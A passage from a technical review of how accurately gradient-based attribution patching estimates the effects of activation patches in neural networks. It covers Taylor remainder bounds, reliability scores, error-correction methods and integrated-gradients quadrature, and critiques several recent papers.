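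Their method can reach any required accuracy by splitting the region into small enough pieces, since ‖δ‖² shrinks quickly with their size. On a quadrotor controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took 0.93 million pieces and 386 seconds. A method using only slope bounds needed 4.89 million pieces and 679 seconds. On small tanh networks with two inputs, the running time rose from 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer to 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three.

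### Automatic bounds on the remainder

*Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) presents AutoBound, an algorithm that bounds the remainder without needing a formula for the Hessian. Given a starting point, a region and a function written as a sequence of simple steps, it returns an interval I such that E lies in I · δ² throughout the region. The interval I · δ² narrows to zero as δ does, whereas earlier methods based on Taylor models give an interval of fixed width for the remainder.

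Streeter and Dillon work through the function exp(x²), starting from x = 0.2 and allowing x to range from −0.5 to 0.5. Here δ = x − 0.2:

1. The first step is v = x², which equals 0.04 + 0.4δ + δ² exactly and lies between 0 and 0.25.
2. On that range, exp(v) equals its first-order estimate at v = 0.04 plus between 0.514 and 0.559 times (v − 0.04)².
3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives terms up to δ⁴.
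4. Since δ lies between −0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm replaces δ³ by an interval times δ², and does the same for δ⁴.

AutoBound gives bounds on E of 0.817δ² and 1.538δ². The Lagrange form, with the full range of the second derivative, gives δ² and 1.926δ². The true value of E/δ² ranges from 1.041 to 1.315 in the region, so AutoBound's upper limit is 17% too high, compared with 46% for the Lagrange form, but its lower limit is slightly worse.

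A companion paper, *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023), reports that evaluating derivatives directly with interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds, and that AutoBound can give much tighter ones. Interval arithmetic is loose because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1. AutoBound reduces this problem but still combines intervals step by step, so its bounds can widen as a function gets longer.

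### Why ReLU networks are different

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region of inputs where the network is linear, so its Hessian is zero there. On the boundaries between regions, the gradient jumps and the Hessian doesn't exist.

The curvature theorems therefore don't apply to a change that crosses a boundary. Entesari and colleagues require only a limit on how fast the gradient changes, so their method covers some functions that lack a second derivative at certain points, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). It doesn't cover a ReLU, because the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and so has no finite limit on its rate of change.

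The integral form still works if the jumps replace the second derivative. Let the path from a to a + δ cross boundaries at fractions t₁, t₂ and so on of its length, and let Jₖ be the jump in the slope of M along the path at tₖ, with the slope measured per unit of t. Then

E = Σₖ (1 − tₖ) · Jₖ.

For the ReLU that moves from −3 to 2, the path crosses the kink at t = 0.6, where the slope jumps from 0 to 5. The error is 0.4 × 5 = 2, as before. In a large network, a patch may cross many boundaries, and the jumps may partly cancel. A worst-case bound can include this cancellation only if it uses the sign of every jump.

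AutoBound includes ReLU among its basic functions because it bounds the remainder directly instead of bounding the second derivative. For a ReLU whose input starts at z = −3 and can reach 2, the tightest bounds proportional to δ² are 0 and 0.08δ², and the upper bound equals the actual error of 2 at δ = 5. The interval widens as the starting point approaches the kink at 0. If δ can be any size, the upper bound is δ²/(4|z|), which is 0.083δ² at z = −3 but 25δ² at z = −0.01.

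### A remainder bound that excludes crossings

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a bound for ReLU networks in the context of pruning. The method replaces a unit's activation with a constant, such as its average, and estimates the effect on the loss from the first- and second-order Taylor terms. The bound covers what remains after those two terms. For one input, it is ρ|δ|³/6, with

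ρ = κ · (norm of the unit's outgoing weights × product of the later layers' norms)³.

Here κ is a limit on the third derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output scores.

The theorem assumes that the whole change stays within one linear region. Asiaee notes that crossing a boundary adds an error that is "not tracked here". Within a region, the output scores depend linearly on the activation, so only the loss function contributes curvature. If M is the difference between two output scores, as it often is in activation patching, the assumption alone makes E zero. The bound therefore does not cover the errors that ReLUs cause.

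Checking the assumption that a change stays within one linear region takes as much computation as measuring the change's effect. Linear regions are convex, so a change stays within one region if the same units are active at both ends. But finding out which units are active after the change requires running the network, and that run also gives the true effect. The assumption holds automatically if no ReLUs follow the changed unit, as in Asiaee's tests on smaller image classifiers, which score units that feed directly into the final linear layer.

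Even within one region, the bound grows exponentially with the number of later layers. Ten later layers with a norm of 2 multiply ρ by 2³⁰, or about a billion. Asiaee concludes that the estimate is more reliable for units near the output, and that the bound does not grow with depth if every weight matrix has a norm of 1.

### Training for low curvature

Training a network to have less curvature lowers L, which reduces the error bound ½L‖δ‖² and limits how much the gradient can change, since ‖∇M(a + δ) − ∇M(a)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. To reduce curvature, Dombrowski and colleagues used smooth activation functions, weight decay (which keeps the weights small), and a direct penalty on the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions. On small image classifiers, explanations changed less under noise, and combining all three methods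 worked best.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Hessian norm alone is misleading, because multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten without making it less linear. The paper instead uses normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm. The largest effect the gradient predicts for a change δ of a given length is ‖∇M‖ · ‖δ‖. For small changes, the error as a fraction of this effect is at most about ½ × normalised curvature × ‖δ‖.

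Srinivas and colleagues present a similar inequality, which uses the maximum curvature over all inputs, as a strict bound. This isn't quite correct, because the gradient can grow along the path. For example, the function eᵃ has a normalised curvature of 1 everywhere, but a step of 1 from a = 0 causes an error of 0.718, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 0.5.

To lower the curvature, they replaced ReLU with a shifted softplus whose sharpness β the network learns, penalised large values of β, and limited the norms of the linear layers. They trained versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 dataset. The fourth column below uses the approximate formula to convert average curvature into the length of change at which the error could reach 10%:

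| Training method | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Change for a 10% error | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 0.0007 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 0.0028 | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 70 | 77.3% | 0.0029 | 160 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 0.0079 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 0.0031 | 500 |

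The best method reduced curvature by a factor of eleven with almost no loss of accuracy, though training took 3.5 times as long. Softplus with weight decay, which Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed, reduced curvature by a factor of four with no extra training time. With low curvature and a gradient penalty together, the gradient also changed only about a tenth as much under random noise.

The improved networks are still far from linear over the distances that attributions use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of the 255 steps in a single colour value is 0.0039. For the best network, the estimated change that gives a 10% error is only about two such steps, whereas gradient times input extrapolates to a black image. These figures are for the most curved direction, so the error in most directions is probably much smaller.

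These networks have low measured curvature but no proven limit on it. Entesari and colleagues penalize their provable bound during training, which reduces accuracy in some networks but not others. On CIFAR-10, a network with convolutional layers reached 61.2% with the penalty, compared with 80.0% for standard training. A six-layer network without convolutions scored 62.1% with the penalty and 61.9% without it.

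The resulting bounds can be tight enough to use. Entesari and colleagues used curvature bounds to prove that another six-layer network correctly classifies between 47.2% and 49.7% of test images under every change of length up to 0.14. They also built networks whose layers all have a slope bound of 1, which makes the curvature bound a sum over layers instead of a product.

None of this helps explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different one. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 had the same drawback.

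### Language models

No one has shown that any of these methods produces a usefully tight certified bound for a full-size language model. The largest network that Entesari and colleagues certify has 4 million parameters, and Sharifi and Fazlyab's tests go up to eight layers of 32 units. Srinivas and colleagues leave self-attention out of their analysis. Zhang and Wang study language models, but their guarantees cover only one patch at a time.

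Transformer components make the problem harder. The slope of a product gv with respect to g is v, which is unbounded, so neither gated neurons nor attention scores have a finite slope bound over all inputs. Normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter these products, but its own slope can be very large. LayerNorm divides by √(variance + ε), so with ε = 0.00001 its slope can reach 316 when the variance is close to zero. To get a realistic bound, one would have to restrict the region to exclude such inputs, then propagate that region through dozens of layers without letting it grow too much.

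A single forward pass gives the exact effect of one known patch, so a certified bound saves computation only if one calculation covers many patches. Such a bound must hold over a large region, where existing methods are weakest. For large models, the practical alternative is to estimate the error on a particular prompt without a guarantee.

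## Estimating the error on a given prompt

Claims about the error on one prompt differ in how much they guarantee. A proved bound, such as ½ · L · ‖δ‖² with L calculated from the weights, always holds if its assumptions do. Estimating L from a few measurements can give too low a value, in which case the error may exceed the calculated bound. A statistical statement comes from random samples and has a known failure rate. For example, a test with 99% confidence gives a wrong answer for at most 1% of samples if its assumptions hold. Methods that work on large language models rely on estimated constants or on samples.

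### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score that compares the second-order Taylor term with the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|D|)

A score of 0.1 means that the second-order term is 10% of the size of the estimate. The score divides by D because the true effect is unknown before patching. If D is zero, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite.

Four steps connect R to the actual error:

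1. Write the error as E = Q + Φ, where Q = ½ δᵀHδ and Φ contains everything of higher order.
2. Let L₃ limit how fast the Hessian changes along the patch, so that after a fraction t of the distance it differs from H by at most L₃ · t · ‖δ‖.
3. The integral form of the remainder then gives |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ (1 − t)t dt = L₃‖δ‖³/6.
4. So |E| differs from |Q| by at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Dividing by |D| gives R − s ≤ |E|/|D| ≤ R + s, where the slack s is L₃‖δ‖³/(6|D|).

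When s is much smaller than R, the score is close to the relative error |E|/|D|. For a GELU unit that moves from 0 to 0.1, R is 0.0798, s is 0.0003 and the relative error is 0.0797. When s is larger than R, the lower limit is negative, so a high score does not guarantee a large error. With the same L₃, doubling the patch doubles R but quadruples s, so the score is least informative for large patches.

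### Checking the cubic remainder

The slack depends on L₃, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by computing Hδ at the start, midpoint and end of each patch and taking the largest rate of change between neighbouring points. They then compared L₃‖δ‖³/6 with the actual remainder for attention heads on 20 prompts.

The bound held for 82% of 2,877 cases in GPT-2 and 95% of 4,152 cases in Gemma-2-2B. It was typically loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma.

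The bound always holds if L₃ is correct. It can fail here because three points give only a lower estimate of L₃, and the Hessian may change faster between them. Suppose a GELU unit moves from −4 to 12. The three points are −4, 4 and 12, where the second derivative is −0.002, −0.002 and 0. The estimated L₃ is therefore tiny, so the bound on the remainder is only 0.16. The actual remainder is 12.2, because the whole bend in the GELU lies between the first two points and the estimate misses it.

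Zhang and Wang note that their estimate also covers only the direction of the patch. This shouldn't cause failures, since Φ depends only on the curvature along that direction. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the Hessian changed fastest. Rounding may explain some of the other failures, since the median remainder was only 0.000018.

The check supports the theory but doesn't reduce the number of patching runs. Computing Hδ at the end of the patch requires running the model with the patched activation, and that run already gives the true effect.

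### When the starting curvature misleads

The score uses only the slope and curvature at the starting point, so it can't detect a bend further along the path. The GELU unit shows when this matters:

| Change in z | D | Second-order term Q | Score R | True \|E\|/\|D\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −3 to 2 | −0.06 | −0.39 | 6.5 | 33.8 |
| 2 to −3 | −5.43 | −1.35 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
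| −3 to 2, with a linear side path | 1.94 | −0.39 | 0.20 | 1.04 |

In the second row, the unit starts saturated and the second-order term has the wrong sign, as shown earlier. The score is still high because the slope at −3 is so small that even a small curvature is large in comparison. Even with the correct L₃ of 0.285, the theorem only bounds |E|/|D| between 0 and 106. The score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but it's a poor measure of the size of the error.

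In the last row, the same activation also reaches the output along a path that bypasses the unit, with a constant slope of 0.4. This path adds 2 to both the estimate and the true effect, so the error doesn't change. But D is now a normal size, and the score falls to 0.20, which is too low to give a warning even though the error is larger than the estimate. Transformers contain many such paths because the residual stream carries every activation past later layers.

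Patching from 2 to −3 also gives a low score, since GELU is almost straight at z = 2. For a ReLU patched the same way, the score is zero, but the error is 60% of the estimate.

### The score as a detector

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify estimates with relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect.

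At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. Recall was 89%, meaning that the flagged group contained 89% of the bad estimates. Precision was 36%, so about two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad:

| Per 1,000 components | Bad estimate | Good estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.3 | 144 | 256 |
| Score below 0.3 | 18 | 582 |

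The threshold is useful for deciding which components to patch, since patching 400 of them would leave only 18 bad estimates. But a score far above 0.3 may not be stronger evidence of a problem than one just above it. If the order of scores within each row were random, the counts would give an AUC of 0.79, but the reported AUC is 0.70. If both results describe the same sample, the false alarms must tend to have higher scores than the bad estimates the threshold caught.

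Zhang and Wang also divided the components into quarters by the size of the patch and, separately, by the size of the true effect. Outside the lowest quarter, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model. The two results are compatible if most bad estimates involve very small patches or effects, where a negligible absolute error can be a large relative one. In that case, the score works well for patches and effects large enough to matter, but the high AUCs would be based on relatively few bad estimates.

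The AUCs within quarters also leave out comparisons between quarters, but a user who applies one threshold to the whole model needs scores that are comparable across quarters. Before patching, the user can sort components by patch size but not by true effect.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of GPT-2 head L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. The head has a score of 1.32, so the threshold flags it, but the actual error is 3.4 times the estimated effect.

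A LessWrong post, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, offers some separate evidence that local derivatives carry useful information. It studies steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The post uses the first three derivatives to calculate how far one can push before the second- and third-order terms exceed a chosen fraction of the linear term. Without the third derivative, this limit is the point where the reliability score equals that fraction, though the post didn't test the score itself. Across eight models, predicted and measured limits correlated at 0.49 to 0.80, counting only cases where the experiment could resolve a limit.

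### The cost of computing the score

A Hessian-vector product gives δᵀHδ without forming the Hessian. Zhang and Wang describe how to get the second-order terms of all components from a single product, which took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching in Pythia-410M. The product uses all the patches at once, and each component's term is the corresponding part of the result.

However, that part also contains the component's interactions with every other component. In the earlier example M = a₁a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the first-order estimate of −6 for zeroing a₁ is exact, so its score should be 0. The combined calculation instead multiplies δ₁ = −2 by −3, the first entry of Hδ. This gives 6 and a score of 6/(2 × 6) = 0.5, which is above the threshold.

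Randomly flipping the signs of the patches and averaging over many products cancels the interactions, but only slowly. On the "John and Mary" task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that with all 1,152 heads included, the noise from interactions in a single product was 77 times as large as a typical head's own curvature. Reducing the noise to the size of that curvature would take about 6,000 (77²) products, while patching every head one at a time would take only 1,152 runs.

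The alternative is to compute one product per component. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues timed this at 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds for an exact patch, so scoring one head took about as long as patching 15. The patches ran in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so batching the products might narrow the gap. But for a single known patch, measuring the effect is faster and more informative than estimating the error.

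### Testing for missed components

Kramár and colleagues take a statistical approach. After running AtP*, their modified attribution patching, they want to know how large an effect could remain among the components with low scores. Their test builds on the random-subset method described earlier:

1. Set aside the K components with the highest AtP* scores, to be tested individually by activation patching.
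2. Apply the random-subset method to the rest, with m runs and inclusion probability p, to estimate each component's effect. If the study covers many prompt pairs, choose one at random for each run.
3. Use a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal variances, to find the smallest threshold θ that each component's effect is unlikely to reach.
4. Report the largest θ found for any component.

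With 99% confidence, no component outside the top K has an effect larger than θ. The test doesn't need the stricter significance level usually used when testing thousands of components, because it reports a θ only if the data rule out an effect of that size for every component. If one component does have a larger effect, the test can report θ only by wrongly ruling out that particular component's effect, which happens at most 1% of the time.

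The number of components still affects how low θ can be. Suppose the changes in output across runs have a standard deviation of 1, with p = 0.1 and m = 10,000. Each component then appears in about 1,000 runs, and its estimated effect has a standard error of 0.033. For a component with an estimate of exactly zero, θ is 0.08. But among 10,000 components with no effect, the largest estimate will be about four standard errors (0.13) from zero by chance, which raises the reported θ to about 0.21. Halving this θ requires four times as many runs.

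Kramár and colleagues tried the test on Pythia-12B with K = 1,024, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed a component with a sizeable effect, the bound reached that component's true effect fairly early. In a study of many prompt pairs with no large misses, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test takes relatively little compute when studying many pairs because each run uses just one pair, whereas testing the top 1,024 components individually takes 1,024 runs for every pair.

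The confidence level depends partly on the assumption that the average changes are close to normally distributed, without skew. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, but suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs, may be more reliable.

The other assumption is that effects are approximately additive. In the M = a₁a₂ example, the interaction reduces the estimated effect from 6 to 3 when p = ½. With enough runs, the test would give 99.9% confidence that no effect is much larger than 3. More runs can't correct this, because the estimate converges to the wrong number. Lowering p to 0.01 brings the estimate to 5.94, but each component then appears in only 1% of the runs.

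With many prompt pairs, the test also measures only the average effect. A component that raises the output by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, so the test won't detect it.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components, if their errors are similar to those of the patched components. Guided-AP, a method Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact patches this way. Two of its three authors also developed the reliability score, and no independent replication of either method appears to have been published.

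On a single prompt, Guided-AP works as follows, with the budget from the main experiments:

1. Run attribution patching on all the components in a layer.
2. Sort them by the size of the estimate and divide them into eight equal groups. Choose eight components at random from each group, for a pilot sample of 64.
3. Patch these 64 exactly and calculate the error E for each.
4. Patch another 192 components, choosing those with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
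5. Use the exact effects for the 256 patched components. For all the others, add the median pilot error to the estimate.

The correction uses the median because a few components have very large errors. Suppose five components have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, which add up to 0.58. Correcting all five by the median, 0.02, reduces the total to 0.50. Correcting them by the mean, 0.116, increases it to 0.77. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

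Zhang and colleagues prove that the median of a random sample of errors is almost as good as the best constant correction, which is the median of all the errors. With 64 measurements, the sample median has at least a 98.8% chance of lying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the errors. If it does, the average error after correction exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 0.4 times the distance between those percentiles. The correction therefore helps when the errors are close together and mostly fall on one side of zero, but it cannot reduce the average error if their median is already zero.

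This describes the average error and does not bound the error of any one corrected estimate, so a single important component can still have a badly wrong score.

The pilot also uses up patches that could have gone to the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Guided-AP with spending the same computing time on patching only those. They tested MLP neurons in three layers of each model, on the "John and Mary" task, factual completion, and subject-verb agreement. The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP:

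| Model | John and Mary | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The Gemma results come from 100 prompts per task, while the 17% for Qwen3-32B comes from only ten. To check whether rounding errors were responsible, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the final scores at higher precision. The gains on Gemma were then 10% to 23%, or 16% to 25% if the pilot measurements also used it.

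On 30 of the Gemma factual prompts, attribution patching's total error was already small, at 1.8% of the total size of the effects. Patching the largest estimates reduced this to 1.7%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 1.2%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so Guided-AP mainly improves the thousands of small estimates, whose errors could add up if summed.

The pilot has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of the nine combinations. For Gemma on the "John and Mary" task, the error almost doubled.

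### Correcting averages over many prompts

Guided-AP can also use errors that recur across prompts. For each combination of model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts. They averaged the errors for each measured head, then added the result to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts. This version uses the mean because the target is an average. It needs no exact patches on the new prompts.

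On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a minority of heads must have caused most of the error.

The correction increased the error by 52% on the "John and Mary" task in Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-8B and on subject-verb agreement, the changes were too uncertain to establish a benefit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how they chose the measurements. They patched the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so a head's measured errors came mainly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. The average of those errors can differ from the average over all prompts. Adding the measured average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large.

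Where the correction helped, calibration was projected to become worth the computing time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter studies, spending the same computing time on exact patches gave lower errors.

Zhang and colleagues also used the calibration data to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. In a projection to 10,000 prompts, with 16 exact patches per prompt, this lowered the error by 12% on the "John and Mary" task in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. For 1,000 prompts, none of their comparisons favoured the learned choice over patching the largest estimates.

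## Corrections that use more gradients or second derivatives

A first-order estimate uses one gradient, taken where the change starts. Guided-AP corrects the estimate's errors with exact measurements of other components. Two alternatives are to take gradients at more points along the change or to add a second-derivative term computed at the start.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

The integral formula for a single unit extends to a whole network. If a component moves in a straight line from a to a + δ, M changes at the rate ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, where t is again the fraction of the distance covered. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change is the integral of this rate:

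Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

Integrated gradients turns this identity into an attribution. Each entry of a gets a score equal to its change δᵢ multiplied by the average slope ∂M/∂aᵢ along the path. The scores add up to Δ, a property known as completeness. If a is a single number, its only score equals Δ however curved the function is.

So if one component changes and everything else stays fixed, integrated gradients gives the same answer as activation patching. It is a poor way to estimate Δ for a single component, because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass, while one forward pass with the component set to a + δ gives Δ exactly. Integrated gradients is more useful for dividing a known effect among the entries of a vector, or when one set of gradients can be used for many components.

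Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between the chosen baseline and the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* presents ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with input (0, 0) and baseline (−1, −1), as a failure of the method. Both scores are zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would switch the unit on. But the output is zero at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to explain. The example shows that the scores don't predict how the output changes beyond those two points.

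### Moving one component or all of them

Zhang and Wang distinguish two ways to apply integrated gradients inside a network. One interpolates each attention head separately. The other, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), interpolates all the components together and gets all their gradients from one backward pass per step. With ten steps and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the first method takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt and EAP-IG takes ten.

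The version that takes less compute moves all the activations together, so each score is a share of their joint effect and doesn't predict the effect of patching one activation alone. For M = a₁a₂ again, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, moving only a₁ to zero leaves its slope at 3 and gives a score of −6, the true effect of zeroing a₁. If both activations move to zero together, the slope for a₁ falls from 3 to 0 and averages 1.5, so its score is −3. The score for a₂ is also −3, and the two add up to −6, the true effect of zeroing both.

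*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses another version, in which only the model's input moves in a straight line and the model computes the internal activations at each step. An activation may then change quickly over one part of the path and slowly over another, but the method still multiplies its total change by the plain average of the gradient, which breaks completeness. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, an internal activation is h = x², and M = h². Both h and M rise by 1, but the average of the slope 2h along the path is ⅔, so h gets a score of ⅔ instead of 1.

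Expected gradients, a related method, takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each example. The average over many examples approaches the same integral, so the method works better for studying a whole dataset than for explaining a single prompt.

### Adding the second-order term

Keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion gives the estimate

Δ ≈ D + ½ δᵀHδ.

Four steps produce the Hessian-vector product and the new term:

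1. Run the model and compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), keeping the record of the calculation so that g can itself be differentiated.
2. Form the single number g · δ, treating δ as a constant.
3. Backpropagate from g · δ to a. Entry i of the result is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which is entry i of Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

The remaining error, Φ, is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. For a small change, the second-order term greatly reduces the error. When the input of a GELU unit moves from 0 to 0.1, for example, the error falls from 0.004 to 0.000007.

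The correction can make the estimate worse when the change is large. For the GELU unit that moves from −3 to 2, the second-order term of −0.39 takes the estimate from −0.06 to −0.45, further from the true change of 1.96. Adding the third-order term takes it to −1.83. Each new term improves the approximation near −3, but the bend that produces the effect is elsewhere.

In Zhang and Wang's experiments, most patches were small enough for a single correction to help. The median errors, relative to the true effect, fell as follows:

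| Patched component | Model | First-order | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |

The main experiments replaced words with random ones, but the improvement also held when one landmark replaced another, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in". On these prompts, average error fell by 54% for GPT-2 and 59% for Pythia-410M.

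The correction only partly fixes the estimate for L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching badly underestimates. It raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still well below the true effect of 0.765, and moves the head from 27th to 12th place.

### Taking several steps

If one step is too long for a second-order estimate, the path can be divided into K equal steps, with a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each. A step of length ‖δ‖/K leaves an error of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6. The K steps together leave at most

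L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

Each step starts from the exact intermediate activation, so errors don't compound across steps. For the GELU unit, L₃ is at most 0.779, so the bound falls from 16.2 with one step to 0.65 with five. The actual error falls from 2.41 to 0.016.

Integrated gradients also approximates the integral using a finite number of points, and its accuracy depends heavily on the quadrature rule, which sets where those points lie. The table compares several of these rules with the second-order methods on the GELU unit. The true change is 1.959 to three decimals.

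| Method | Backward passes | Estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | −0.060 | 2.02 |
| One second-order step | 2 | −0.448 | 2.41 |
| Gradients at the start of five steps | 5 | 1.403 | 0.56 |
| Gradients at the end of five steps | 5 | 2.500 | 0.54 |
| Gradients at the middle of five steps | 5 | 1.962 | 0.004 |
| Average of start and end, five steps | 6 | 1.951 | 0.007 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | 1.974 | 0.016 |
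| Gradients at the end of ten steps | 10 | 2.231 | 0.27 |
| Gradients at the middle of ten steps | 10 | 1.959 | 0.001 |

Using the gradient at the start or end of each step gives an error of about half a step times the change in slope over the whole path, so doubling the number of steps halves the error. With the gradient at the midpoint, the errors from the two halves of each step nearly cancel, and doubling the number of steps divides the error by about four if the function is smooth.

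The second-order terms mainly correct the error from taking gradients at the start of each step. Multiplying the curvature by the step length and summing over the steps gives roughly the total change in slope, and the start-point rule is off by half the step length times this total. Averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step makes almost the same correction, and needs only K + 1 gradients instead of K gradients and K Hessian-vector products.

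Midpoints also have a better worst-case bound. With n midpoints, the error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24n²). K second-order steps take as much compute as 2K midpoints, and setting n = 2K makes this bound 16 times smaller than the second-order method's.

The second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so the second-order terms add nothing. If a ReLU's input moves from −3 to 2 in five equal steps, the multi-step method gives 1, the same result as using only the gradient at the start of each step. Using the gradient at each step's midpoint gives the true change of 2.

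### The published comparison

Zhang and Wang compared multi-step second-order correction with integrated gradients for single heads. They say that integrated gradients used S quadrature points but don't name the quadrature rule. The rule matters because common implementations don't use the best one. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues average ten gradients, each taken at the end of a step, and *Matryoshka Attribution* also uses end points. Arora and colleagues call integrated gradients imprecise because it relies on numerical estimation, but midpoints could remove some of that imprecision with the same number of gradients.

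The table shows the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects. In the names task, the model completes the sentence about John and Mary. In the years task, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
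|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |

The Pythia-410M names task resembles the GELU example. One step more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it below the first-order figure.

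When each method used ten backward passes, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the multi-step method and integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks. The multi-step method did better on the names task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. The Qwen result has a p-value of 0.041, which is weak evidence given nine comparisons. Matching the methods by number of backward passes also slightly favours the second-order method, because backpropagating through a gradient takes longer than computing one.

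Zhang and Wang also report that five second-order steps had a lower error than 35 steps of integrated gradients on the Pythia names task (18.0% against 18.5%), and conclude that their method is more accurate with 3.5 times less compute. But integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of 17.3%, lower than both.

This rise in error from 17.3% to 18.5% is a reason to be cautious about the whole comparison. For a head on its own path, both integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia's factual prompts, their errors are instead 63.9% and 64.4%. Errors this close suggest that both methods have nearly converged, but to something other than the measured effect.

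The same floor appears on the Pythia names task. The bound on the remainder is 25 times smaller with five steps than with one, but the error falls only from 47.5% to 18.0%. Taking the median of the estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps lowers it only to 17.6%.

Zhang and Wang don't explain the error floor, but a mismatch between their integrated gradients and activation patching could produce it. They describe activation patching as inserting a clean value into a corrupted run. They describe their integrated gradients as moving one head from its clean to its corrupted value while everything else stays clean. These changes can have different effects because a head's effect can depend on the model's other activations. It is unclear whether the experiments contain this mismatch. To explain the floor, it would have to matter much less for GPT-2's names task, where the errors fall to about 3%.

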